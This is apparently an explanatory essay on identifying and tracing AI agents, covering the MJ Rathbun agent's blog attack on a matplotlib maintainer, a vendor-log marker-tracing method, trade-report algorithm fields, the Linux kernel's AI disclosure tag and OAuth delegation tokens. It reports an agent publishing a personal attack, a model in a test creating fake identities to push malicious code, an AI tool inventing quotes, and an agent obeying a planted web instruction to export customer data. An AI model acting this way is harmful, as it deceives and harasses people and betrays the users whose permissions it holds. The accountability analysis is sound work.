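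The account openly belonged to an AI agent. Its website mentioned OpenClaw, and its profile described a "scientific coding specialist" whose mission was to improve research software. GitHub had a public, timed record of the agent's proposals and comments. Shambaugh used this record to show that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that software was acting by itself at the time. But the record could not show whether someone had told the agent to attack him, because a single message would have been enough.

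The account did not reveal who owned the agent, which AI model it used or what instructions it had. Nobody had to register to run OpenClaw. A reader of Shambaugh's blog searched for the profile photo and found that it showed Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943. The agent's own statements did not help either. In one comment it wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments, but also that it had deployed itself.

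### The operator's statement

Shambaugh appealed for the owner to contact him, anonymously if they wished. To rule out impostors, he asked them to send him a unique key and post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the sender controlled the account, without revealing their name.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In a statement quoted by Shambaugh, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, answer comments and write a blog, usually in messages of only five to ten words. When it reported a comment on its work, they typically replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to act more professionally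 but left it running.

The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when it was right. It contained no instruction to harm anyone. The file also invited the agent to rewrite it, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

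Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He had no activity log apart from GitHub's. The messages between the operator and the agent could show which explanation is right, but nobody could make an anonymous operator produce the originals.

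Even if the statement is true, the operator deserves much of the blame. They might not have foreseen an attack on a particular person, but they gave a combative agent a public blog and told it to respond as it liked. They could have read the article, taken it down and switched the agent off at any time, which is far more control than an employee asleep during the 2 a.m. export had. According to The Decoder, the operator apologized conditionally: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." They are not known to have faced any other consequence.

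### What Shambaugh could do

Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. He thought it worked, but reported that about a quarter of the comments he saw online still sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The account then became inactive. He had no way to force the operator to explain, apologise or pay.

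Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in principle, but that finding out whose computer it runs on is "impossible". Chocron and colleagues think investigators can solve individual cases by combining platform records, network logs, payment trails and legal orders, but that each case needs a separate investigation across several organisations. A volunteer complaining about a hostile blog post would struggle to get such an investigation started, so "impossible" was close to true for Shambaugh.

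That same week, the news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. After he complained, the site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh called this an example of the system working, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with. AI had produced falsehoods about him in both incidents, but only Ars Technica had a name and a reputation to protect.

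An investigator who starts from an account name may look for a person an agent invented, or treat the work of several agents as the work of one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test the institute ran in July 2026 with internet access on and some safety filters off. In the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, which the maintainer refused. One agent also left behind accounts that later agents found and used.

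### Tracing an agent through its vendor

Many agents run on the user's computer but send their text to a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which Chocron and colleagues call the vendor. The vendor's logs link each session to an account but don't show what the agent did elsewhere, which is all a victim sees.

Chocron and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in a test of one of its agents. The two companies identified the source only when they connected their investigations.

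The proposed solution is to plant a marker in something the agent will read, then look for it in the vendors' logs. The procedure has four steps:

1. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a marker in the agent's path. It might answer the agent's message with a reply that contains the reference code RMA-7T4Q19.
2. The authorised party notes when the agent read the marker and sends the marker and a narrow time window to every participating vendor.
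3. Each vendor searches the text that its models received during that window.
4. A vendor that finds matches ranks the sessions and accounts. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or return the results for further investigation or legal process.

In the tests, the search found every reference code the researchers had planted in a conversation. Codes in web pages were harder to find because an agent often strips or summarises a page before the model reads it. When a language model processed the page this way, the best-placed visible codes survived more than 60 percent of the time.

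Chocron and colleagues use a combination of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood, the topic and a habit of speech, as the marker in text that an agent might reword. The authorised party randomly picks a few features from a longer list and works them into the conversation. A session counts as a match if the vendor's software detects enough of them. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the agents that read the marker. The last column below applies the measured error rates to 10,000 unrelated sessions.

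| Material | Features needed for a match | Marked items found | Unmarked items wrongly matched | False matches per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.2% | 20 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 200 |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

With the first threshold, a vendor with 10,000 unrelated conversations in the window would get about 150 innocent accounts along with the right one. The list is a set of leads, and suspending everyone on it would wrongly blame many people. A second, different marker could shorten the list considerably. If false matches were independent, only about two of the 10,000 unrelated conversations would match both markers, though a user who happened to write in the marked style might well match both.

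The real error rates could be higher or lower than these. A language model wrote the test conversations, and the figure for hacking exercises comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and hacking exercises were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the features easier to detect. The researchers did not try the search on a vendor's live logs.

The method requires the vendor to have kept the text, the time and the account, and to search them honestly. The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case could recover from the car the data that Tesla had failed to find, but a victim of an agent would usually have no second copy. The method cannot trace an agent whose model runs entirely on the operator's equipment. Operators can also weaken it by altering what their agents read, although in the tests this often made the agents worse at their tasks.

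MJ Rathbun would have been a fairly good candidate for this search. It read and answered comments on GitHub, so GitHub's abuse team could have posted a marked comment and noted when the agent replied. Chocron and colleagues also accept any sufficiently long text as a marker if it is unique within the window, so Shambaugh's comment refusing the code might have worked if the vendor still had its logs. The operator had switched between several companies' models so that no single company saw everything the agent did, but a match at any one of them would have been enough.

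However, other people's agents can also read a public comment. Once the story spread, many people probably asked chatbots to look at the discussion, as Shambaugh did, and the marker could have entered their sessions. The vendor would have needed to check which session wrote the agent's reply, not just which sessions had read the comment.

Even a correct match identifies only an account, so investigators would still have to find out who was using it.

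### The privacy cost of tracing every agent

A system that can trace every agent can also trace the people who use them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, imagines someone who tells an agent to find a flight to a job interview that their employer must not find out about. The flight must also accommodate a medical condition and cost less than a certain amount. Ordinary web tracking might show visits to several airline sites, but the instructions to the agent contain the traveller's medical condition, budget and plans for the interview.

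Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, worries most that different services could link an agent's activities and track its user across sites. She accepts that identifying agents can help determine liability, but points out that a service can often check whether an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave it. An airline needs to know that the agent may spend the money and needs a passenger's name for the ticket, but it doesn't need to know about the interview.

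Chocron and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem because users do not have to register their agents or identify themselves to every website. The vendor runs the search internally, and the authorised party does not see unrelated sessions. This is much better for privacy than an identifier that every service can read and compare.

But the vendor has to keep a record of what each customer's agent reads, including the flight request. Keeping these records longer gives victims more time to report harm, but it also leaves more for a thief to steal or a government to demand. An official could also misuse the search by planting a marker on a page for whistle-blowers and asking vendors whose agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, keep an audit trail of them and review matches before acting. These safeguards are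 sensible, but they would offer little protection in a country where the authorities themselves are the threat.

The case of MJ Rathbun's operator shows how hard it is to tell evasion from ordinary caution. Using several vendors made the agent harder to trace, but a person with a medical condition might do the same to keep any one company from learning too much about them. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt. That seems right, especially since amateur detectives could easily have accused the wrong person.

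Shambaugh has called for rules on identifying AI, tracing its owners and holding operators liable, and for requiring platforms to enforce them. The case for tracing is strongest when an agent publishes articles, contacts strangers or submits code, because other people then bear the risk. It is much weaker when an agent only reads pages for its user. A platform such as GitHub could require a verified contact for each account that an agent uses to post, and disclose the contact's name only under a legal order. This would still expose people who need to hide from the platform or the courts, but it would affect far fewer people than tracing every agent.

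### What an agent's name is worth on its own

An agent's identity has some value even when nobody can connect it to a person. Because MJ Rathbun's website said it was an AI agent, Shambaugh could apply matplotlib's rule about human contributors. He also knew the attack did not come from an obsessive person who might want to hurt him physically. Because the agent kept using the same account, he could reconstruct its 59 hours of activity, and other projects could block it.

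Most of these benefits last only as long as the agent keeps its name. MJ Rathbun's account was ten days old when the agent proposed the change to matplotlib. The operator could have abandoned the account and started again with very little loss, and a ban would then have punished nobody. Shambaugh also could not tell from the name whom to question or sue over the attack.

The operator had given the agent its own accounts, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends, and this protected the operator's private data. But the accounts weren't linked to a named owner. Inside a company, a registry can supply that link, or an access token can identify both the person and the agent. On the open internet, someone would first have to verify who the owner is.

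## Market orders and Linux patches that name both person and software

MJ Rathbun's account named only the software, and Shambaugh could not find a person behind it. Participants in financial markets and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, already know the people they deal with, and both groups have tried to record the software separately. European investment firms have done so since January 2018, when the EU's MiFID II market rules took effect. Kernel developers introduced a rule for AI-written code in 2026 and dropped half of it within the year.

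### Two fields in a European trade report

When an EU investment firm buys or sells shares, it must normally report the trade to a regulator by the end of the next working day. The report has one field for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within the firm and another for the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out.

Firms often use different software to make investment decisions and to execute them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) describes investment decision algorithms as those that determine what to buy or sell. Execution algorithms then send the orders to the market. According to ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, trading is algorithmic when a computer automatically determines individual features of an order. An AI agent that chose an order's price or timing would probably meet that definition.

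Suppose Anna Weber, a German portfolio manager born on March 14, 1985, decides to buy 40,000 shares in a carmaker for a pension fund whose money her firm manages. Buying them all at once could push up the price, so she gives the order to a program that buys small amounts throughout the afternoon. The reports on these purchases would include the following entries.

| Field | Entry | What the regulator learns |
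|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The pension fund's 20-character code | Who bought the shares |
| Investment decision within firm | DE19850314ANNA#WEBER | Weber chose the investment |
| Execution within firm | SLICER07 | A program controlled the buying |

Weber's code combines her nationality, her birth date and the first five letters of her first name and surname, with a # added to "Anna" because it has only four. Some countries use a national identity number instead. The firm chooses the algorithm's code, but it must use a different one for each algorithm, keep it the same in every market and never reuse it. A regulator could therefore search for the firm's SLICER07 and find everything the program had bought that month.

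If a second program had chosen the shares, its identifying code would replace Weber's, and neither field would name a person. Other EU rules make up for this. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise an algorithm before the firm uses it, and the firm must be able to work out which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order. The regulator has to ask the firm for that information, because it is not in the trade report.

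Each field also holds only one name, so the report reduces a joint decision to one participant. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* requires a firm to determine who had primary responsibility if several people made the decision. The execution rule works the same way when a person and an algorithm both took part. Firms must set their criteria in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient name after a loss.

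Another EU regulation requires exchanges to store the details of every order for five years, including the same two fields, even if the order never led to a trade. This helps regulators investigate manipulation, which can involve orders that a trader always meant to cancel.

### The operator behind the program

Rule 576 of CME Group, which runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and other futures markets, requires people who enter orders to use their own operator ID. An automated trading system uses an ID that belongs to the person or team running it, and a separate tag shows whether the order was manual or automated.

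If Weber's program traded futures at CME, the exchange would receive the ID of whoever was running it that afternoon. That ID is more useful than the European code, SLICER07, when a program goes wrong and the exchange needs someone to stop it quickly. The code is more useful for comparing one program's behaviour across markets.

The best-known trading cases have depended on facts that neither system records. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it. The rest went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A report naming the trader for the decision and the algorithm for the execution would have been correct, but it would not have shown that the order was a mistake.

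British regulators fined the bank about £62 million in 2024. They found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up without reading all its warnings, and that the bank had no control that would have rejected the whole order. The trader made a serious mistake, but the bank had designed a check that was easy to click through.

In 2015, an American jury convicted Michael Coscia, who had used a program on CME's markets to place large orders and cancel them almost immediately, which moved prices in his favour. There was no doubt that he was responsible for the program. The programmer he had hired testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as a decoy. An operator ID could link Coscia to the orders, but this testimony helped show what he intended.

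### The kernel's tag and signature

Thousands of developers email changes, called patches, to the Linux kernel project. If the maintainer of the relevant part of the kernel accepts a patch, it becomes a commit, a permanent entry in the project's public history. Every patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. The project introduced this line in 2004, after the software company SCO claimed that Linux contained code it owned.

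*Sign your work*, a copy of the kernel's instructions, explains that the Signed-off-by line certifies that the signer wrote the patch or otherwise has the right to pass it on as open source. The line does not certify the code's quality, so a developer could truthfully sign a patch they had never tested.

AI tools made the signature harder to interpret. In *Supporting kernel development with large language models*, Corbet (2025) reported on a talk in which the kernel developer Sasha Levin described a fix in Linux 6.15. A large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, had written the entire fix, including its description. Levin had reviewed and tested it, and the commit credited him.

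Levin then proposed adding instructions for AI tools to the kernel's files. The Linux news site LWN reported that another developer, Vlastimil Babka, called this premature because the project first needed rules for people. He feared developers would think the instructions covered everything and that they "don't need to concern themselves with anything more".

According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers agreed at their 2025 summit that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin wrote this up in a patch titled *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, which included a notice to AI assistants that they must read the policy before contributing.

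The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, released with Linux 7.0 in 2026, asked contributors to add a line such as "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus", which named the tool and model version. AI agents could not add a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify a patch's origin. The person submitting the patch had to review all the AI-generated code, check that it complied with the kernel's licence, and take full responsibility for it. The policy therefore kept the older promise about a patch's origin and added a duty to review the code.

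Unlike the 2 a.m. log entry, a commit with both lines would show that software was involved and that a person had accepted responsibility for the result. The signer adds their name on purpose, as a lawyer does when filing a document.

### Why the kernel dropped the tag

The tag depended on contributors being honest, and Levin had not committed to enforcing it. On July 1, 2026, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026) proposed replacing the tool and model names in the tag with "LLM". Brauner argued that the names gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. By September, the tag requested in the Linux kernel documentation was just "Assisted-by: LLM".

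Brauner was probably right that a reviewer learns little about a particular patch from a model's name. But if developers later discovered that one model tended to make a certain security mistake, they could use the name to search for all the commits it had helped write, a search the shorter tag made impossible.

Other developers wanted to remove the tag altogether, and argued about it in a mailing-list thread titled *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. Stoakes (2026) quotes Jeff Layton's complaint that the tag was not "universally followed". Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, did not care what the tag said, but wanted to keep it because he reviewed a patch differently if an LLM had helped to write it.

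Hildenbrand (2026) found the tag much less helpful. If a patch had no tag, he could not tell whether its author had used an LLM. If it had one, he still did not know how the LLM was used, which might have been to design the whole change or only to write the tests. Konstantin Ryabitsev later suggested adding a few words to the tag, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". This would have given reviewers a better idea of where to look, with almost no extra work, but Ryabitsev did not ask for it to be included in the revised policy.

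Even honest disclosures could be lost, because at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by tags before accepting patches, which Corbet (2026) wrote "would seem to undermine the whole policy". A patch titled *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst* was meant to strengthen the rule by warning contributors that leaving out the tag might impede acceptance of their work.

In September, Linux creator Linus Torvalds blamed AI, mostly as a joke, for an unusually large test release. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, wrote that the kernel's AI disclosure tag could show whether he was right, but later figures suggest that counting the tags would have given only a minimum for AI use. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of the 18,533 commits in Linux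 7.3 had the tag, while developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors did not know about the disclosure rule, and others deliberately ignored it.

Levin cited these problems in October when he proposed abolishing the tag his own policy had introduced. Kroah-Hartman now agreed. Laurent Pinchart objected that the project still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some people would not meet them. Torvalds replied that developers should understand their code, whatever tools they use, and dismissed the "idiotic concept" of banning AI for particular tasks. By November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer mentioned the tag, but it still required human signature and review.

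Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post that strongly opposes the change, quotes LWN's report that contributors should put this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The information would no longer have to appear in the permanent history. LPAR objects that when someone finds a serious defect, nobody will easily be able to tell whether an LLM wrote the code.

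The criticism is fair, although an investigator could look for the original letter in the public archives of the project's mailing lists. The cover letter helps a reviewer decide whether to accept a patch. Someone investigating a failure three years later would probably start with the commit, which may name only people.

Removing the tag does not change the signer's formal responsibility, since using AI was never an excuse for a bad patch. But it may affect how harshly others judge the signer. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants blamed the user less when the story included other possible causes, and the tag would have told readers about one such cause, the AI.

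### Whether the person had checked

A sign-off on an AI-written patch shows that the signer accepted a duty to review it, but not whether they spent an hour on 20 lines or a minute on 2,000, or whether they knew enough to spot the mistake. Similarly, Weber's code in the trade report shows that she chose the shares, but not whether she had all morning to decide or was working through a list from another program.

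Part of the kernel documentation comes closer to requiring a record of what someone checked. An AI assistant that finds a significant bug must try to reproduce it, write a fix and test the fix. If it could not build or test the fix, it must say so explicitly. It then leaves the result for a person to review and must never send anything itself. If a developer signed a patch marked as untested and the patch broke something, the warning would be good evidence of what the developer knew.

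The kernel also has a "Reviewed-by" line for people who check someone else's work. Brauner's patch had three. People who add this line state that they have carried out a technical review, but they don't guarantee that the code will work. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that the project now also uses an AI from Meta to review code. An AI review may catch mistakes that a tired maintainer would miss, but it cannot take over the signer's duty to review AI-written code.

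### Naming the people who checked a face match

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to be able to keep logs automatically. The Act requires naming the people who checked a result only for remote biometric identification systems, which can compare the faces of people in a crowd with a database. This requirement does not cover systems that only confirm someone's claimed identity, such as face recognition on a phone.

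The logs of these systems must include at least the following:

- when each use of the system began and ended
- the database it searched
- the input that produced a match, such as a face from a camera
- the people who verified the result

Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate.

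The Act originally had these rules start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest. If the delay took effect, companies do not have to comply yet.

A similar field in the 2 a.m. log would have been empty if nobody had checked the export. An investigator would then have known that the company let an agent copy its whole customer list without review, which is more useful than knowing whose token the agent used.

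By requiring competence and authority, the law also comes closer to ensuring that the people named in a log have practical control. Suppose a camera at a railway station matches a passenger to a wanted man, and two officers confirm the match. If they arrest the wrong person, the log identifies the officers to question, and their employer must be able to show that they had the training to judge the match and the power to reject it. The kernel's policy requires a human signer but doesn't specify what that person must know.

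But Article 12 does not require a record of how long the officers looked at the images or how many other matches they had to check that day. Two officers handling hundreds of matches in a shift could approve them as automatically as the marketing analyst who clicks through every request. Their names would still be in the log, and they could easily become the moral crumple zone for a system that produces too many false matches. The Act gives them some protection by separately requiring suppliers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. If the real error rate were much higher, the officers could show that the supplier's figures had led them to trust the system too much.

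## Access tokens that carry two identities

European trade reports have had separate fields for people and algorithms since 2018. Access tokens have been able to carry a similar pair of identities since January 2020, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693). The standard, by Jones and colleagues, defines impersonation and delegation and specifies how an agent can obtain a token that identifies both the agent and the employee whose permissions it uses.

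### The 2 a.m. export with one identity and with two

An access token often consists of a short list of labelled fields, which the authorization server signs so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. Under impersonation, the token behind the 2 a.m. export might contain these fields (the values are invented):

```
{
  "iss": "login.company.example",
  "aud": "sales-database",
  "sub": "employee-318",
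  "scope": "customers.read customers.export"
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" the service it is meant for. "Scope" lists what the holder may do. "Sub", short for subject, identifies the person whose permissions apply. The database checks the signature, finds the employee in "sub" and adds a line to its log:

```
02:00:14  employee-318  export  customer-list
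```

Under delegation, the token has one more field, "act", short for actor:

```
{
  "iss": "login.company.example",
  "aud": "sales-database",
  "sub": "employee-318",
  "scope": "customers.read customers.export",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-7" }
}
```

The log entry could then look like this:

```
02:00:14  employee-318 via agent-7  export  customer-list
```

The standard defines the "act" field in the token but doesn't specify what to log, so the database's developers still have to choose to record the agent. The field holds only information that identifies the actor, not the task the agent was working on or when it started.

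### How an agent obtains the token

The exchange takes place before the agent contacts the database:

1. The employee logs in, and the authorization server issues a token that identifies the employee. The standard calls it the subject token.
2. The agent obtains a token of its own, the actor token, which identifies it as agent-7.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorization server and specifies which service it wants to use and which permissions it needs.
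4. The server checks that the tokens are valid and that agent-7 may act for this employee. The employee's token can include a "may_act" field that lists who may do so. Otherwise the server relies on the company's own rules.
5. The server issues a new token, with the employee under "sub" and the agent under "act".
6. The agent presents the new token to the sales database, which carries out the export if the permissions allow it.

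The actor token is optional. If the agent sends only the employee's token, the server can issue a new token that identifies only the employee. Even when the server receives both tokens, the standard lets it choose whether to include both identities in the new one. A company can therefore use token exchange throughout its systems and still have logs that list only employees. An auditor would learn more by inspecting an issued token than by asking whether the company supports the standard.

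The exchange also leaves the original tokens valid. If the sales database accepts the employee's first token, the agent can skip the exchange and appear as the employee. The company can prevent this by making that token valid only at the authorization server, or by denying the agent access to it after the exchange.

### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose agent-7 only coordinates tasks and gives the export to a second agent, exporter-2. The second agent trades in the token it received for a new one, and the server places the earlier actor inside the current one:

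```
"sub": "employee-318",
"act": {
  "sub": "exporter-2",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-7" }
}
```

The outermost "act" identifies the agent making the request. Agents that handled the work earlier are nested inside it, with the earliest deepest. This nesting would close part of the attribution gap that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes, in which every agent has a valid identity but nothing links the last one to the person who started the task.

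The standard requires a service to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors, listed in the nested entries, are "informational only". If the company discovered that agent-7 was following planted instructions, a database that obeyed the standard would not refuse exporter-2 merely because the token listed agent-7 as an earlier actor. The company would have to intervene earlier, at the authorization server, where agent-7 is still the current actor when exporter-2 asks for its token.

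This rule probably simplifies access decisions, because a database would otherwise need a policy on every agent that might have handled a request. The database can still log the whole chain, but investigators would learn from it only which agents took part and in what order, not whether each one stayed within its limits.

For instance, agent-7 might have permission to read customer records but not to export them, while the token that reaches the database permits both. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a proposal for agents that work across companies, holds that each step should only be able to narrow the authority it passes on, but explains that often only the token issuer's policy enforces this. A database run by another company cannot use the token to check the earlier limits, so it has to trust the first company's server.

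### The case for ending impersonation

South wrote *Identity Management for Agentic AI* for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for logging in to one service with an account from another. The paper recommends that agents stop impersonating users and instead prove, with each request, what a user has delegated to them. South argues that logging an agent's calls as the user's own creates "a black hole for accountability and forensics".

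A token with two identities also lets a company set different rules for the employee and the agent. Many companies put a checkpoint, such as a gateway, in front of their services to decide which requests may pass. If the token identifies agent-7, the checkpoint could let the employee export the customer list but refuse the agent, much as AWS customers can now block deletions that carry an agent's label. This is a stronger argument than the one about forensics, because the rule would have prevented the export, while a better log entry would only have described it.

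A separate identity also makes an agent easier to stop. South recommends that companies be able to delete an agent's identity centrally and have every connected system withdraw the agent's access. If the agent is impersonating an employee, the security team must either work out which of the employee's sessions belong to the agent or lock the employee out too.

South also describes Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which lets the agent ask for consent after the employee has gone home. The request goes to the employee's phone with a short description of the action, and the agent can do other work while it waits. At 2 a.m. the employee would probably have been asleep, so the export would have waited until morning. The authorization server would then have recorded the employee's decision about this particular export, which is much better evidence of consent than an identity in a token.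 The record would be weaker evidence if the employee received hundreds of requests a day and approved them all.

WorkOS, a company that sells login and access software, supported South's work on the paper, and many of the contributors work on digital identity, so they have some reason to see accountability as a problem that identity systems can solve. The criticism of impersonation still holds up, but South expects too much of the logs. The paper claims that with delegation, a log would "unambiguously record not only who authorized an action" but also which agent performed it.

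The token shows whose permissions the agent used, but not whether that person authorised everything the agent did in the database, so it cannot support the first half of that claim. The employee may have granted those permissions weeks earlier so that the agent could prepare sales reports, and may never have heard of the export.

### What the agent's identity would settle

The table below compares the two kinds of log entry in six versions of the 2 a.m. case, assuming that the agent always uses the exchanged token and that the database records both identities.

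| How the export happened | Entry with one identity | Entry with two identities |
|---|---|---|
| The employee exported the list by hand | employee-318 | employee-318 |
| The employee told the agent to export it | employee-318 | employee-318 via agent-7 |
| The agent misread a request | employee-318 | employee-318 via agent-7 |
| A web page contained a planted instruction | employee-318 | employee-318 via agent-7 |
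| A thief logged in with the employee's password | employee-318 | employee-318 |
| A thief copied the agent's token | employee-318 | employee-318 via agent-7 |

The agent's identity would help an employee whose manager mistakenly believed the employee had typed the command. The remaining dispute would be only about blame, roughly as it was for Rafaela Vasquez after the Tempe crash.

An access token that carries two identities does not show whether the person ordered an action, the agent misread a request, or the agent followed a planted instruction. Telling these apart would take a record of why the agent acted.

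The entry still lists the employee as the source of authority, and a manager could easily read "employee-318 via agent-7" as meaning that the employee sent the agent to fetch the list. Engineers say the agent acts "on behalf of" the employee, which correctly describes whose permissions it uses, but the agent may not be doing what the employee wanted. In the planted instruction case, the agent used the employee's permissions to do what an attacker wanted, and the token has no field for recording the attacker.

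The entry could also help a guilty employee avoid blame. Someone who wanted to steal the customer list could tell the agent to export it and later point to the agent's identity in the log. People are just as responsible for an export they order as for one they do themselves, so a manager should check what the employee told the agent to do before accepting that excuse.

The thief in the last row who copies a bearer token gets both identities, because they are part of the token. Engineers can make the copy useless on its own by tying the token to a secret key that stays with the agent, which must use the key to sign each request. This does not help if the thief takes control of the computer where the agent runs, since the key is there too.

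### Where the agent's identity gets lost

Software that reads JSON Web Tokens, the most common token format, is supposed to ignore fields it does not understand unless a particular application requires otherwise. This lets engineers add fields without breaking older services. But it also means an old sales database could accept a token with an "act" field, carry out the export and log only the employee, without raising an error.

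A company might use a gateway to connect agents to such a database. South describes how a gateway can accept a token with full details of the agent and exchange it for the simple key that the old system requires. The gateway's log would record both identities, but the database's log might record only the key's owner. This is a sensible way to keep old systems in use, provided investigators know they need the gateway's log.

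The same thing can happen with newer tools. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to tools and data. The agent contacts an MCP server, which then contacts a service such as Salesforce or GitHub. According to South, the protocol's authorization rules cover the agent's connection to the MCP server, but the server's connection to the service often relies on custom code. In those cases, whether the service receives the agent's identity depends on how that code was written.

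Some steps do not use OAuth. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the IETF's auditing proposals, asked for guidance on chains where one step uses a browser cookie, an API key or a company's own kind of session token. An API key is a long password for programs, and it usually has no place to record a chain of actors. The same problem arises when an agent clicks through a website in the employee's browser, because the site receives the employee's cookie and no exchange takes place.

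Shared credentials weaken the record even where every service supports the "act" field. If three agents use the same credentials, "agent-7" could mean any of them. The "sub" field, which identifies the person, can be just as vague. In Nguyen and colleagues' server case, a restaurant owner and a neighbour shared an account. A token with two identities could have shown that an AI was involved, but "sub" would still have identified only their joint account.

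South points out that people increasingly share one agent in a chat channel or codebase, where each of them may have different permissions, and that no popular protocol supports this. If five salespeople give instructions to one agent, the company might set the token's "sub" field to whoever connected the agent to the channel. The log would then list that person for exports that a colleague had requested.

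An identifier can also be valid without being linked to any developer or company. Some MCP systems have let any program register itself and receive one, which South considers a high risk for businesses. An investigator who found such an identifier under "act" could learn little more from it than Scott Shambaugh could from the name MJ Rathbun.

### The software and the running copy

Even a well-managed identifier can be ambiguous. Flanagan describes a discussion at the IETF's November 2026 meeting about the identifiers that OAuth assigns to programs. She observes that engineers have not always been precise about whether such an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it.

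Suppose the employee had three copies of the same agent running overnight, one summarising email, one preparing a sales report, and one researching competitors on the web. If agent-7 identifies the product, the log entry does not show which copy exported the customer list. An investigator looking for a planted instruction would have to search all three sessions. With an identifier for the running copy, like the conversation number that Steele's tool adds to AWS logs, the investigator could go straight to the right session.

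South wants logs to record the specific running agent, and agent identities to include the model, its supplier and its version. The version could matter a great deal to the employee. If the supplier had replaced the model that evening with one more likely to misread requests, the employee could hardly have foreseen the change. But a specific agent may run for only a few minutes, so its identifier is useful only if someone keeps the records it points to.

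Companies that sell identity systems have begun to treat agents as a separate kind of account. South names Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and a product from Okta among those that let a company find, approve and audit agents much as it does employees. In Microsoft's design, a company creates agents from a "blueprint", which describes a kind of agent, and each agent gets its own identifier. This identifier is more precise than a product name, though one agent could still work on several tasks at once.

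Microsoft also lets a company give an agent its own user account, because some systems accept only user accounts. A log would then show an account that looks like an employee's but belongs to software. This could confuse an investigator who did not know about the arrangement, but at least the agent's actions would not be logged under a real employee's name.

South's main worry about these products is that each vendor is developing its own system and the systems work together poorly. An agent that Microsoft's system identifies clearly might appear in another supplier's database as an unfamiliar string of characters. This matters little when an agent uses only its own company's systems, but much more when it books a flight or buys supplies from another company.

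### A proposal for linked audit records

The IETF is reconsidering parts of OAuth because of agents. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that its OAuth group held several online meetings in September to examine whether long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less direct human involvement. She cautions that a proposal does not become a standard just because the group discusses it.

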